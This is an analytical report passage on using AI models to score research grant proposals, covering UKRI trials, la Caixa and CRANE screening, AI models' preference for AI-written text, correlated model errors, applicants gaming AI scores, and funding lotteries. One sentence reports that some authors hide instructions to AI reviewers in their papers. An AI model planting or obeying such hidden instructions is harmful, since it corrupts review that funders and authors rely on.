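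The best of the six was the largest version of Google's Gemma 3, with 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned). Its ranking correlated at 0.19 with individual reviewers' scores, compared with 0.24 between two reviewers. Its correlation with the reviewers' average scores was higher, at 0.26, because an average contains less error and is easier to agree with. In the model of review scores, one reviewer would correlate at about 0.34 with the average of three others.

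| Call | Proposals | AI and one reviewer | Two reviewers | AI and one panellist | Two panellists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPSRC 1 | 524 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.51 |
| EPSRC 2 | 709 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.49 |
| ESRC 1 | 282 | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.08 | 0.23 |
| ESRC 2 | 752 | 0.18 | 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.30 |

The gap is much wider for panellists, whose scores correlated on average at 0.38 with each other and 0.14 with the model. Part of this gap is artificial, because panellists share access to the reviewers' scores and comments before giving their own, and the model did not have them.

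Thelwall and colleagues also report that choosing the better of two proposals by Gemma's scores would agree with the reviewers' average 57% to 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

### What that agreement is worth

The same model of review scores can convert these correlations into selection quality. A single review with a reliability of 0.24 has a correlation with merit of 0.49, the square root of 0.24. If the AI score and the reviewer agree only because both reflect merit, their correlation is the product of their correlations with merit. Gemma's correlation with merit is then 0.19 divided by 0.49, or about 0.38.

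For a funder that supports the top 10% of proposals, this gives the following results.

| Scores used | Average merit of the funded 10% |
|---|---|
| AI alone | 0.67 |
| One human review | 0.86 |
| Two human reviews | 1.09 |
| Two human reviews and the AI score | 1.17 |
| Three human reviews | 1.22 |

Replacing one of three reviewers with this model would therefore do little harm, and much less than dropping the reviewer. The funder would have to rescale the AI scores first, because they vary so little that they would hardly affect a plain average. Thelwall and colleagues also suggest using AI to replace one reviewer, find the weakest proposals or flag cases where the human scores look odd. Several of them belong to a team that received £106,078 from UKRI to test such roles, including a "meta-reviewer" that combines other people's opinions, according to The Open University's *KMi nets £106k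 UKRI grant*.

The calculation may overstate the AI's accuracy, because some of the agreement between the model and the reviewers may come from both giving higher scores to fluent prose or fashionable topics. In that case the true correlation with merit is below 0.38, and adding the AI score strengthens a bias the reviewers already have. The calculation may also understate the AI's ability, since the model was given only the "Vision" and "Approach" sections, while the human reviewers had the whole application. The prompt also covered the team, costs, ethics and data plans, but the sections on these were missing.

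### Whether stronger models would do better

All six models are much weaker than the best models of late 2026, mainly because UKRI required models that could run offline for confidentiality, and the largest open models need expensive equipment. The published correlations therefore probably underestimate what AI can do now, but it is hard to say by how much.

Model size made some difference in the UKRI test. The smallest Gemma, with 1 billion parameters, did substantially worse than the largest. But DeepSeek R1 and Qwen 3, which have 32 billion parameters and reason step by step before answering, did worse than the 27-billion-parameter Gemma. The comparison is not quite even, because these two models ran slowly and so received only the long version of the instructions. *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (Sandström and Thelwall, 2026) cites earlier research on scoring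 journal articles, which found that medium-sized open models did nearly as well as larger online ones such as ChatGPT.

Because reviewers make errors, even a model that measured every proposal's merit exactly would correlate at only about 0.49 with a single reviewer and 0.70 with the average of three. Gemma's 0.26 is well below 0.70. A model that did much better than 0.70 would have to be predicting the reviewers' shared biases as well as merit.

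Agreement between AI and expert scores can vary widely even within one institution. Thelwall and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Ding and colleagues of proposals to a large physics facility, where correlations ranged from about 0.2 to 0.8 depending on the year and the AI tool. Proposals to one facility are more alike than those in a general funding call, so the higher figures may not apply there.

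Sandström and Thelwall tested a much older set of proposals: 142 applications for postdoctoral fellowships from the Swedish Medical Research Council in 1994, which are public under Swedish law. They scanned the printed pages, corrected the text by hand, translated the Swedish parts and removed personal information. The prompt mentioned the year repeatedly so that the models would not mark down ideas for being out of date. Scores from several medium-sized models had an average correlation of 0.22 with the experts' scores.

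Gemma achieved the highest correlation, 0.33, when it read only the title and summary. With the full text, its correlation fell to 0.24. This difference could easily be chance in a sample of 142, but it raises the possibility that the model was not assessing the research plan at all. Sandström and Thelwall suggest that, when models score published articles from their abstracts, they may recognise topics and methods that experts in the field tend to value. A model that works this way would be useful for ordinary projects but unreliable for unusual ones.

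The models' scores for the Swedish applications also agreed more with each other (0.34) than with the experts' scores (0.22). Some of what the models' scores had in common therefore did not reflect what the experts valued, and averaging several models would not remove it. The models were not necessarily wrong, though. A 1997 study of these applications by Christine Wennerås and Agnes Wold found that women had to be substantially more productive than men to get the same scores, and a model can correlate less well with biased scores because it is fairer. A modern model may also have been trained on text showing which ideas from 1994 later succeeded, which no reviewer could have known then.

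### Which weaknesses a model notices

Thorne and colleagues tested whether a model notices problems that should get a proposal rejected, which a correlation does not show. They took six computer science proposals to EPSRC and made 42 kinds of damaging change, such as inflating the budget, removing key staff, compressing the timeline or deleting explanations of technical terms. OpenAI's small open model GPT-OSS-20B then reviewed each damaged version. Three other models judged whether the review had criticised the fault, and two of them matched a human judge exactly on 50 sampled cases.

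The reviews caught about one fault in five. The result depended on how the model read the proposal. In the simplest set-up, it read the whole proposal at once, often more than 30,000 tokens (words or parts of words). Reviewing groups of related sections separately worked better.

| Planted fault | Caught when reading everything at once | Caught when reading by section |
|---|---|---|
| Poor fit with the funding call | 35% | 53% |
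| Wrong or unjustified costs | 26% | 36% |
| Irrelevant partners or missing outcomes | 4% | 30% |
| Unrealistic timeline | 21% | 27% |
| Vague or unexplained text | 1% | 15% |
| Missing skills or key staff | 7% | 11% |

In a third set-up, the model imitated a panel by writing five reviews in different roles, such as a cost analyst and a sceptic about methods, then ranking them and combining them into one. The panel took far more computing than a single review but did no better at finding faults, and its scores were the least consistent of the three set-ups.

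The best results, on fit with the call, are less impressive than they look because the researchers made those changes to the call documents, not the proposals. Thorne and colleagues think the model noticed them partly because it had seen many similar calls in training. The results on clarity may be poor because language models are good at guessing what an unexplained abbreviation means, so they rarely object to one, whereas a human reviewer from a neighbouring field gets stuck.

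Experienced EPSRC reviewers judged most of the AI comments valid, but the comments focused more on compliance, such as data protection rules, than on whether the project deserved public money. Such a model seems more useful for checking a proposal against rules than for judging its quality. This may be why AI seems to work in some other public programmes, where eligibility and financial facts probably decide more cases than they do in research. Thelwall and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Marques and colleagues in which AI help with assessing public funding applications, including those from companies, apparently saved effort without reducing accuracy.

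Thorne and colleagues did not give the damaged proposals to human reviewers, so nobody knows how many of the faults people would have caught. Six proposals from one university department are also a narrow sample. Still, a small model that misses nine out of ten cases where a team lacks key people or skills should not reject proposals by itself.

### La Caixa: a model flags, two people decide

The "la Caixa" Foundation in Barcelona was the first funder known to use AI to screen research proposals in earnest. According to the news report *When AI rejects your grant proposal*, it acted partly because reviewers complained that they often had to assess immature proposals. *AI-assisted pre-screening of biomedical research proposals* (Carbonell Cortés, Parra-Rojas and colleagues, 2024) describes the original pilot, in which an algorithm suggested to a human overseer which proposals to remove.

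The foundation trained three algorithms on successful past applications and uses them to estimate whether a new proposal has a low chance of selection. The UKRI test, by contrast, relied on a prompt alone.

1. The foundation received 714 biomedical proposals, and the algorithms flagged 122 of them (17%).
2. Two human reviewers looked at each flagged proposal. They reinstated 46 and confirmed the other 76.
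3. The foundation rejected those 76 without a full review. A proposal leaves the process at this stage only if the AI and both reviewers consider it weak.
4. The remaining 638 went to specialist reviewers, and 34 won funding.

The foundation's reviewers reinstated 38% of the proposals its algorithms flagged for removal, so the algorithms alone would have removed many that at least one expert thought worth a full review. The foundation says, however, that it removes only proposals with no chance of selection.

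The human check uses up part of the saving. Sandström and Thelwall report that a full assessment takes three detailed reviews, so rejecting 76 proposals avoided 228 of the 2,142 detailed reviews that the round would otherwise have needed, but reviewers had to make 244 quick reviews. If a quick review takes a quarter of the time of a detailed one, the screening saved about 8% of the reviewing time. That is useful, but it would not help much when applications are growing as fast as they have since 2022.

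### CRANE: AI rejects half

CRANE (2026), the cybersecurity network, announced a call in June for projects of up to nine months, with grants of up to £50,000. Members could lead only one bid each and had to register their interest in advance. Proposals were due by 31 July, and the network planned to hold its panel in early September and announce results by 11 September. That left about six weeks to recruit reviewers from its own members and collect their reviews.

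The call document warned applicants that the network "may use AI tools in initial assessment", but did not name a tool, a cut-off or any test of accuracy. It said that reviewers would be accountable for their reviews and that the award panel would make the final ranking decisions. Times Higher Education revealed on 25 September that the AI had rejected half of the proposals on its own, though most applicants would have taken the document to mean that AI would help a reviewer. No reviewer was accountable for those rejections, and the panel never received the rejected proposals.

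There is a case for what CRANE did. Thelwall and colleagues suggest that AI decisions might be acceptable on their own for small grants, where expert time costs too much relative to the grant, and CRANE's grants were small. The calculation above also gives some support to this approach when a funder supports 10% of its applicants and an AI screen with Gemma's estimated accuracy first rejects half of them.

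| Procedure | Average merit of funded projects |
|---|---|
| No screening, three reviews each | 1.22 |
| Random rejection of half, then three reviews each | 0.98 |
| AI rejection of half, then three reviews each | 1.21 |
| AI rejection of half, then six reviews each | 1.36 |

If the funder gets three reviews for each proposal that remains after AI screening, it halves the reviewing and chooses projects almost as good as before. If it spends the saved time on more reviews of the remaining proposals, it chooses better projects than before. The AI removes some excellent proposals, but three human reviewers also miss many, and the AI adds information that the reviewers do not have.

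However, these gains depend on the model's errors being unrelated to the reviewers' errors, and on a correlation with merit of about 0.38. CRANE published no evidence that its tool was that accurate. If the tool had been no better than chance, the average merit would have fallen to 0.98. The UKRI test also used proposals from 2023, when AI wrote less of the text, and a model may favour text that another model wrote.

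An average can also hide a serious loss when a few exceptional projects account for most of the value. In the same example, an AI screen that rejects half of all proposals removes about 24% of the best tenth. One that rejects 17%, the share that la Caixa's algorithms flagged, removes about 4%. If the model is worse at recognising unusual projects, it will reject more of the most valuable ones. The size of the cut matters a great deal, but a funder has to make a large one to save much reviewing.

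Checking the rejections would have taken CRANE little time. Its proposals were limited to 4,000 words, which takes about 20 minutes to read, and the shortest to 1,500. Two quick readings of each rejected proposal, as at la Caixa, would have taken each reviewer an hour or two. The omission was especially awkward for UKRI, which supports the network and had just promised to keep human judgement central to funding decisions.

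### Mistakes that leave no trace

AI screening can look more accurate than it is because the funder sees only one of its two kinds of mistakes. If the AI lets a weak proposal through, reviewers give it a low score and the funder learns of the mistake. If the AI rejects a strong proposal, nobody reviews it, the project may never happen, and the funder has nothing to compare with the AI's decision.

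According to a summary by the consultancy Technopolis Group, Nagarajappa and colleagues' 2026 study of an Indian national funding programme found that automated screening could exclude promising proposals before experts saw them. Thelwall and colleagues note that the study does not name the model or describe its methods in detail, which makes it hard to generalise from.

Human reviewers also reject good projects that then produce no results. But rejected applicants can normally read and dispute written reviews, and different reviewers will judge their next application. If several funders adopt the same model, it may reject a project at all of them for the same reason.

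La Caixa's use of two reviewers reveals some of the AI's mistakes. The 46 reinstated proposals went through full review, so the foundation can check how they scored and whether any won. If they had been typical of the 638, two or three would have won grants. The 76 rejected proposals are harder to assess. If they had been a random sample of all 714, three or four would have won, which is roughly the most the screening would have lost unless it did worse than chance. The reviewers' agreement with the AI is only partly reassuring, because people who know that a model has flagged a proposal may look for reasons to reject it.

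Training on past winners could also make mistakes persist. If the foundation later retrains its algorithms on newer rounds, the proposals they rejected can never appear among the successes, so a type of project that they wrongly score low would keep getting low scores.

A funder can measure these hidden errors by sending a random sample of the rejected proposals to full review without telling the reviewers. Sampling 30 of la Caixa's 76 rejected proposals would take 90 reviews, about half of what the screening saves in a round. Their average score would be accurate to within about 0.36 standard deviations, enough to tell whether the rejected proposals as a group are clearly weak or ordinary. The foundation could spread the reviews over three rounds by sampling ten proposals in each. UKRI's planned test on past applications avoids part of the problem because reviewers have already scored those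 proposals, but only the funded ones have results.

CRANE's promised reassessment of every application, which Times Higher Education reported on 5 October, may be a better check than any of these. If the new reviewers do not know which proposals the AI rejected, their scores will show how good the rejected half was. Under the assumptions above, about a third of the winners should come from the rejected half if the tool was as accurate as Gemma, and about half of them if it was useless. The £580,000 budget pays for only about a dozen of the largest grants, so the difference would be between four winners and six, which could easily be due to chance. The reviewers' scores for all the proposals would be more informative if CRANE publishes them alongside the AI's original decisions.

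## What happens when AI scores text that AI wrote

The UKRI test used proposals from 2023, but a funder that adopts AI scoring now will often apply it to proposals that applicants drafted or polished with similar models. Accuracy measured on older proposals may not carry over, because models tend to score AI-written text above human text and different models tend to make the same mistakes. Applicants can also keep revising a proposal until a model scores it higher.

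### Higher scores for AI-written text

The best-known evidence comes from product advertisements. Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2024), in *AI-AI Bias*, showed models two advertisements for the same product, one by a person and one by a model, and asked which product to choose. They later extended the study to more models and published it in PNAS in 2025. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, rebuilt the published results from 21,828 individual choices. Models chose the product with GPT-4's description 77% to 95% of the time, while human judges chose it 36% of the time.

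The results for abstracts of scientific papers, which are closer to proposals, are less clear. In the 2024 version, most models chose GPT-4's abstract over the human one at least 70% of the time, but human judges also chose it 60% of the time. Laurito and colleagues called this case inconclusive because the AI abstracts may have been better.

Żatuchin also tested whether models favour their own text over that of other models. The models chose their own text only 1.9 percentage points more often than expected (95% interval -0.8 to 4.6), so the true figure may be zero. If that holds for proposals, an applicant does not need to know which model the funder uses.

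Results from hiring are more mixed. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, had several models rewrite 2,245 résumés from before generative AI and then judge the versions. In simulations of 24 occupations, candidates who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified candidates with human-written résumés. DeepSeek-V3 also favoured its own résumés over those of other models, but GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 did not do so consistently.

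The test closest to grant review is in *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II* (Liu, Krishnaraj and colleagues, 2026). For each of eight research projects, a young researcher in the field wrote a one-page plan, and three AI assistants each wrote one from the same title, background and goal. Four senior researchers and two newer AI models then scored all 32 plans from 1 to 5 without knowing who had written them.

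| Scored by | Human-written plans | AI-written plans |
|---|---|---|
| Four human reviewers | 3.52 | 3.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.59 | 4.47 |
| ChatGPT Pro 5.5 | 3.47 | 4.41 |

People and models gave the human plans nearly the same scores, so they disagreed almost entirely about the AI plans. Both models scored the AI plans higher in all eight projects, while the human reviewers preferred the human plan in five. The gap was largest for clarity and structure, where the AI plans scored close to 5, and smallest for whether the methods suited the goal. Liu and colleagues found no sign that either model favoured its own company's writing.

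The sample of eight projects is small, and the one-page plans are much shorter than real proposals. The human reviewers were also co-authors of the study and often disagreed with each other. However, an AI had already checked the grammar of the experts' plans, so typing errors do not explain the gap.

A bonus of this size, at least about 1.5 times the standard deviation of the scores for human-written plans, would matter most while only some applicants use AI. Suppose half the applicants to a call write with AI, their projects are as good as the others', and AI scoring gives them a bonus of 1.5 standard deviations. If the funder supports the top 10% by that score, about 96% of the winners will have used AI. The average merit of the winners falls by only about 16%, because the funder still picks the better projects among the AI users. The bonus therefore harms fairness much more than it harms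 the quality of the funded projects, and it stops affecting the ranking once everyone writes with AI.

### When reviewers share their mistakes

In the model of review scores, merit has a variance of 1 and each review's error has a variance of 3.17, so a single review has a reliability of 0.24. With three reviews whose errors are independent, the funded top 10% have an average merit 1.22 standard deviations above the mean. Suppose half of each error is the same for all three reviewers, perhaps because they all overrate fluent prose.

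1. Each error now has a shared part and an individual part, each with a variance of 1.585.
2. Two reviewers agree on merit and on the shared error, so their scores correlate at (1 + 1.585) / 4.17, or 0.62.
3. Averaging three reviews shrinks only the individual part, from 1.585 to 0.528. The average score has a variance of 1 + 1.585 + 0.528 = 3.113.
4. The correlation between the average score and merit is 1 divided by the square root of 3.113, or 0.57. Multiplying the unrounded figure by 1.755 gives an average merit of 0.99 for the funded projects.

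Agreement has risen from 0.24 to 0.62, while the average merit of the funded projects has fallen from 1.22 to 0.99. A funder that saw only the scores and put 0.62 into the Spearman-Brown formula would calculate a reliability of 0.83 for the average score and expect an average merit of 1.60. Shared prejudice raises agreement just as better judgement does, so the funder could not tell from the scores alone which had happened.

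More reviews would not solve the problem, because even an unlimited number of reviewers with this shared error would reach only 1.09, the same as two independent reviewers.

### How much error models share

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, uses a formula from survey statistics to work out how many independent opinions a panel is worth. If k reviewers have errors that correlate at c on average, they are worth

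n = k / (1 + (k − 1)·c)

In the worked example c is 0.5, so three reviewers are worth 1.5 independent ones.

Kohli had nine models from seven companies judge whether one sentence follows from another, using the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. The models' errors correlated at 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. Ten human annotators on the same tasks were equivalent to about four to six, so people also share mistakes, but fewer than the models do. When all nine models agreed, they were still wrong 9% of the time, whereas independent judges would almost never be unanimously wrong.

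In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten AI judges choosing the better of two answers were equivalent to 3.5 independent judges, which implies a correlation of about 0.21. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), the errors of several copies of one model correlated at 0.68, so ten copies were equivalent to only 1.4 independent forecasters. The table applies these figures to three reviewers, assuming that each alone is as accurate as a human reviewer.

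| Three reviewers | Correlation of errors | Independent reviews they are worth | Average merit of the funded 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent reviewers | 0 | 3.0 | 1.22 |
| Different models (*Agreement Overstates Evidence*) | 0.21 | 2.1 | 1.11 |
| Different models (Kohli) | 0.39 | 1.7 | 1.03 |
| Worked example | 0.50 | 1.5 | 0.99 |
| Copies of one model (*Preference Optimization*) | 0.68 | 1.3 | 0.94 |

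These correlations come from short questions with a known answer, and nobody has measured them for proposals. They also depend on how much shared error counts as too much. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out that two models that both fail on hard questions will agree more than chance predicts, even if neither influences the other. For example, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini correlated at 0.74 to 0.82 across 568 forecasting questions, but some events surprise every forecaster. Kohli's adjustment for difficulty still left at least two-thirds of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges unexplained.

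Better models may make the problem worse. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared over 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random guessing. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

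Kim and colleagues also simulated employers who each used a randomly chosen model to rank the same applicants, then interviewed the top quarter. With 20 such employers, about 20% of applicants got no interviews. If each employer had picked interviewees at random, only 0.3% would have got none. Some of the 20% were probably unsuitable, but a researcher whose work several funders' models underrate would have similar difficulty getting funded.

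Models seem to underrate research that exposes problems. *LLM-REVal* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025) paired papers on the failures, risks or biases of AI systems with papers that proposed new methods and had the same human scores. Three models from different companies all scored the papers about problems lower, by 0.3 to 0.5 points out of 10.

### Revising a proposal until the score rises

A model's score is also easier to raise than a human reviewer's, because an applicant can have a model score every draft within minutes. In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) had a model rewrite 60 papers submitted to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, using an AI review of each paper. One rewrite cost about $0.25 and raised the AI score by an average of 0.45 points out of 10 across 24 combinations of prompts, rewriting models and reviewing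 models. Most of the changes were stylistic, such as more words like "robust" and "consistent". The more substantial ones were mostly interpretations that the experiments did not support. Some authors also hide instructions to AI reviewers in their papers. Most conferences forbid this, but an openly acknowledged rewrite breaks no rule.

Some of the gain from revising can be real. Li and colleagues had a model revise low-scoring papers in response to AI reviews, and scores for the human-written papers rose by about 0.3 points. People checked 174 criticisms that better text could in principle answer and found that the revisions had dealt with 47% of them. However, scores also rose by 0.25 points when a model polished 40% of a paper's text without changing the content.

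Grant proposals are more exposed to this than papers because they consist largely of plans for future work, while papers report experiments that rewriting cannot change. A model can add a plausible timeline, a fallback plan and a list of risks in seconds, even if the applicant has prepared none of them. Liu and colleagues' AI reviewers gave human-written plans particularly low marks for how they specified data, software and equipment, topics that are easy to write more about.

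Applicants to UKRI could already do this quite precisely. UKRI publishes its criteria, and anyone can download the model that came closest to matching its reviewers in the 2026 test. In one call, that model's scores were so close together that an extra 0.31 points on the six-point scale would lift an average proposal above 84% of its rivals.

If revising with AI raised every applicant's score by the same amount, the ranking would stay the same. But the gains will depend on how much effort applicants put in and how good their tools are. Suppose an AI score correlates with merit at 0.38, as estimated from the UKRI test, and revising adds gains that are unrelated to merit but vary as much as the original scores did. The correlation then falls to 0.27. If a funder relied on the AI score alone, the average merit of its top 10% would fall from 0.67 to 0.47 standard deviations above the mean.

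A trial on past applications, such as the one UKRI plans, cannot detect this loss of accuracy, because those applicants were not writing for a model. The AI could be accurate in the trial and become less accurate once applicants learned that the funder used it.

### What conference review shows

Machine-learning conferences provide the closest field data, because many of their authors and reviewers already use AI and ICLR publishes reviews of rejected papers as well as accepted ones. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (Sharma, Joachims and Dean, 2026) analysed over 125,000 pairs of papers and reviews from three conferences, using word frequencies to identify those with substantial AI text.

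Sharma and colleagues found no clear evidence that AI-assisted reviews favour AI-assisted papers. AI-assisted reviews gave ICLR papers higher scores than other reviews did, and the gap was 0.38 points out of 10 larger for papers also written with AI help. This was because AI-assisted reviews were especially generous to weak papers, and more of the AI-assisted papers were weak. When the researchers compared reviews of the same paper, the 0.38-point difference shrank to 0.10, which could be chance. It was also not statistically significant in any of four bands of paper quality.

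This is reassuring, but the test could have missed a moderate effect because the comparison by quality included only 333 papers with AI text. The method also detects AI help rather than full AI authorship, and the scores came from people who could overrule the model. When Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4o review papers by itself, it scored nearly all of them 6 or 7, whatever their quality.

On *AiraXiv* (2026), an AI-run publishing platform, AI-generated papers received lower AI scores than human-written ones, consistent with the conference data. Neither result contradicts Liu and colleagues, who held the project constant and compared only the writing. Conference papers written with AI differ from the rest in quality as well as style. Models probably do score AI prose higher when the underlying work is the same, but this is hard to see in real submissions because weaker papers contain more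 AI prose.

The evidence on shared error is stronger. In Baumann and colleagues' experiments, two AI scores for the same paper correlated at 0.49, but AI scores correlated with human ones at only 0.15. If conference reviewers are about as reliable as grant reviewers, only about a fifth of the agreement between the models reflects merit. This estimate is rough because it rests on 60 papers, but the pattern matches the worked example.

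Baumann and colleagues also compared how well human and AI review scores predicted ICLR's decisions on 8,015 papers that had both kinds of review. In pairs of one accepted and one rejected paper, the accepted paper had the higher average human score 82% of the time and the higher average AI score 71% of the time. Part of the gap arises because most papers had more human reviews than AI ones, and the people deciding may also have discounted reviews that looked AI-generated.

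Models may also be weak at identifying the very best submissions. In *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026), which covers 300 ICLR submissions, three models rated accepted papers above rejected ones, but the OpenAI and Claude models gave relatively low ratings to the papers that the conference had selected for talks. A conference can tolerate that, but a funder that supports one proposal in ten needs to find the strongest ones.

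Conference reviewers also choose their own AI tools or use none, so a funder that screened every application with one model would have more shared error than any of these conferences. The nearest equivalent is Agents4Science, a 2025 online conference for papers with AI as the main author. According to *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (2025), three models reviewed 253 papers and human experts then assessed the top 79. No expert read the other 174, so nobody knows how many good papers the models missed.

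### No results from funders yet

No funder appears to have published data on how AI-written proposals fare when AI scores them. La Caixa has screened proposals with AI but has not reported the results for AI-written ones.

A funder could fill this gap with its own archive by estimating how much AI text each group of proposals contains, scoring the proposals with a model and comparing those scores with the reviewers' scores. If the model's scores rose with the amount of AI text and the reviewers' scores did not, the model would be giving higher scores because of the writing.

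### How much the remedies help

Using different models helps less than one might expect. In the table above, replacing copies of one model with different models raises the average merit from 0.94 to between 1.03 and 1.11. Kohli found that a panel with one model per company did no better than the full panel, and that in each of the three pairs with the most similar errors, the two models came from different companies. Changing the prompt made almost no difference, and asking the models to reason step by step increased the shared error. Cleverer ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges.

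Xu and colleagues reduced AI models' preference for AI text by 17% to 63% by telling the models to ignore who wrote a résumé, or by adding smaller models that were worse at recognising their own writing. At least a third of the preference remained, and nobody has tested these methods on proposals.

Human reviewers help more, provided they judge without seeing the AI scores first. If one of the three reviewers in the worked example is a person whose errors are unrelated to the models', the average merit rises from 0.99 to 1.13, which recovers more than half of the loss. Baumann and colleagues warn that people who see a model's suggestions may defer to them, in which case the human review would repeat the models' shared error.

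Reviewers who use AI seem to correct some of its tendency to give high scores. GPT-4o alone scored human-written ICLR papers 1.6 points higher than human reviewers did, while reviewers who used AI scored them only about 0.25 points higher. But some of those reviewers probably used AI just to polish their text, so the comparison exaggerates how much reviewers correct the model's scores.

AI can also add to human review without replacing any of it. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists rated 2,960 criticisms of 82 published papers. The AI reviewers raised the same issues as each other far more often than the human reviewers did, but 26% of the issues they found had not been raised by any human. According to *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026), AI reviews at the AAAI conference on artificial intelligence cost less than $1 per paper, which OpenAI covered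 by donating the computing credits.

Questioning applicants should also reduce shared error, because their answers contain information that is not in the proposal. *Fair or Flawed?* (Sikimić, 2025) recommends letting applicants reply to their reviews and letting reviewers overrule AI suggestions. Written replies offer little protection because applicants can have AI write those too, so an interview is the stronger check. In Times Higher Education, Geraint Rees suggests that funders judge what AI agents cannot simulate, such as a researcher's track record, although that favours people who have already won grants. None of these proposals comes with a measurement of how much error it removes. A funder that interviews its shortlist could supply one by recording the panel's scores before and after each interview and checking whether scores fall most for the proposals that AI had rated highest.

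## How a funding lottery works and what it should cost in quality

Some funders now choose among some of their good proposals by lottery instead of ranking them all. Lotteries differ in who enters the draw and in whether experts read the proposals before or after it. These choices largely determine how much selection quality a funder gives up.

### Four designs

In a pure lottery, the simplest kind, the funder checks that applicants are eligible and then draws winners from the whole pool until the money runs out, without reviewing proposals. Wang cites a 2022 survey in which scientists generally rejected a pure lottery but accepted one held after peer review had screened the applications.

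In the most common design, reviewers score every proposal as usual, the funder rejects those below a minimum quality, and the rest have an equal chance of being funded. New Zealand's Health Research Council began doing this in 2013, and the British Academy and Germany's Volkswagen Foundation have since adopted versions of it, as Goldberg, Fanti and Shah report in *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (2025). Fang and Casadevall proposed a variant for the NIH that sets the size of the pool instead of a minimum score. If there were money for 10% of applications, reviewers would pick the best 20% to 30% and a computer would draw the winners. Applications that lost the draw would go into the next one four months later, so applicants would not need to rewrite them.

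A third design draws lots only among applications that nearly tie at the funding line. *Rethinking the Funding Line at the Swiss National Science Foundation* (Heyard, Ott and colleagues, 2021) describes the best-known version, which the foundation developed.

1. Panel members score the proposals from 1 to 6.
2. A statistical model estimates how much of each score reflects the proposal, how much reflects that panel member's strictness, and how much is noise.
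3. From these estimates the model calculates how likely each proposal is to be better than each of its rivals. This gives the proposal an expected rank and a range that has a 50% chance of containing its true rank.
4. The funder sets a provisional funding line at the expected rank of the last proposal it can afford.
5. It funds proposals whose whole range lies above the line and rejects those whose whole range lies below it. The rest enter a draw for the remaining money.

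Heyard and colleagues applied the method to a 2020 call for postdoctoral fellowships. In the medicine panel, it funded five proposals, rejected five and drew two winners from the other four. The science and engineering panel also drew two winners from four proposals, and the other three panels needed no draw. Chance decided only 4 of the 32 fellowships. The foundation chose a 50% range for political reasons, to keep the draws small.

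In the fourth design, lottery-first, the funder holds the draw before anyone writes a full proposal. A German foundation that funds new ideas in university teaching did this in 2024 (Luebber, Krach and colleagues, *Lottery before peer review is associated with increased female representation*, 2025).

1. Applicants sent 6,033 expressions of interest of up to 1,500 characters.
2. Staff checked eligibility and excluded identical or very similar entries from the same working group, which left 5,792.
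3. The foundation drew 500 of these.
4. The people it drew had seven weeks to write a full proposal of up to 9,000 characters, and 461 did so.
5. Two experts and a student reviewed each proposal, and a committee chose 152 to fund.

The foundation needed about 1,400 reviews. If all 5,792 eligible applicants had sent full proposals, it would have needed more than 17,000.

### The case for drawing lots

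Fang and Casadevall argue that reviewers can weed out bad proposals but cannot rank the good ones, so the NIH already runs a lottery "without the benefits of being random". One benefit would be openness about how many good proposals go unfunded for lack of money. In one year the US National Science Foundation judged 68% of its applications worth funding but funded only a third of those. With a lottery, the agency would publish that fraction as the odds of the draw.

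In *Reply to “Funding by Lottery”* (2016), Casadevall and Fang call bias in the present system perhaps the best argument for a lottery. However, a lottery after review removes only part of the bias, because biased reviewers still decide who enters the draw. Suppose two groups of applicants have equally good projects, but reviewers score one group 0.3 standard deviations too low. If the funder supports the top 10% of proposals by score, the success rate is 12.6% for the favoured group and 7.4% for the other. If it instead draws one in three from the top 30%, the rates are 11.7% and 8.3%, which narrows the gap by about a third.

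The other main argument concerns wasted effort. *Contest models highlight inherent inefficiencies of scientific funding competitions* (Gross and Bergstrom, 2019) treats a funding call as a contest that researchers enter by spending time they could have spent on research. Each researcher knows how valuable their idea is, but the funder sees only the proposal. Researchers decide how strong a proposal to write by weighing a better chance of winning against the extra time it takes. The model measures everything in units of scientific value.

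The result is simplest if reviewers make no mistakes. Researchers with slightly weaker ideas would write equally strong proposals if that paid off, so the winners must write proposals strong enough that copying them isn't worthwhile. The research that each winner gives up is then

loss = (v\* + b) × g(v) / g(v\*)

Here v is the value of the winner's idea, v\* is the value of the weakest idea that wins, and b is the value of private rewards such as promotion. The function g measures how hard it is to write a proposal of a given strength about an idea of a given value. Gross and Bergstrom assume that good ideas are easier to write up, so g falls as v rises.

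When a funder supports fewer projects, v\* and the loss both rise. A lottery lowers the loss because researchers compete only for a place in the draw, which is worth less to them than a grant. The table applies the formula to the model's illustrative figures, in which ideas are worth between 0.25 and 1, weak ideas are the most common and b is zero.

| Per grant | Fund the best 10% | Draw one in three from the best 30% |
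|---|---|---|
| Value of the funded research | 0.84 | 0.73 |
| Research lost to writing proposals | 0.69 | 0.49 |
| Net gain | 0.15 | 0.24 |

The lottery funds weaker projects but leaves science better off, because it wastes less time. Gross and Bergstrom did not estimate these figures from data, so only the direction of the result is informative. Real reviewers also make mistakes, which reduces the waste in an ordinary competition because improving a proposal then raises an applicant's chances less. But private rewards increase the waste without improving the selection. If they are large and few applicants win, science can lose more from the competition than it gains from the grants.

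### Whether the effort argument survives cheap writing

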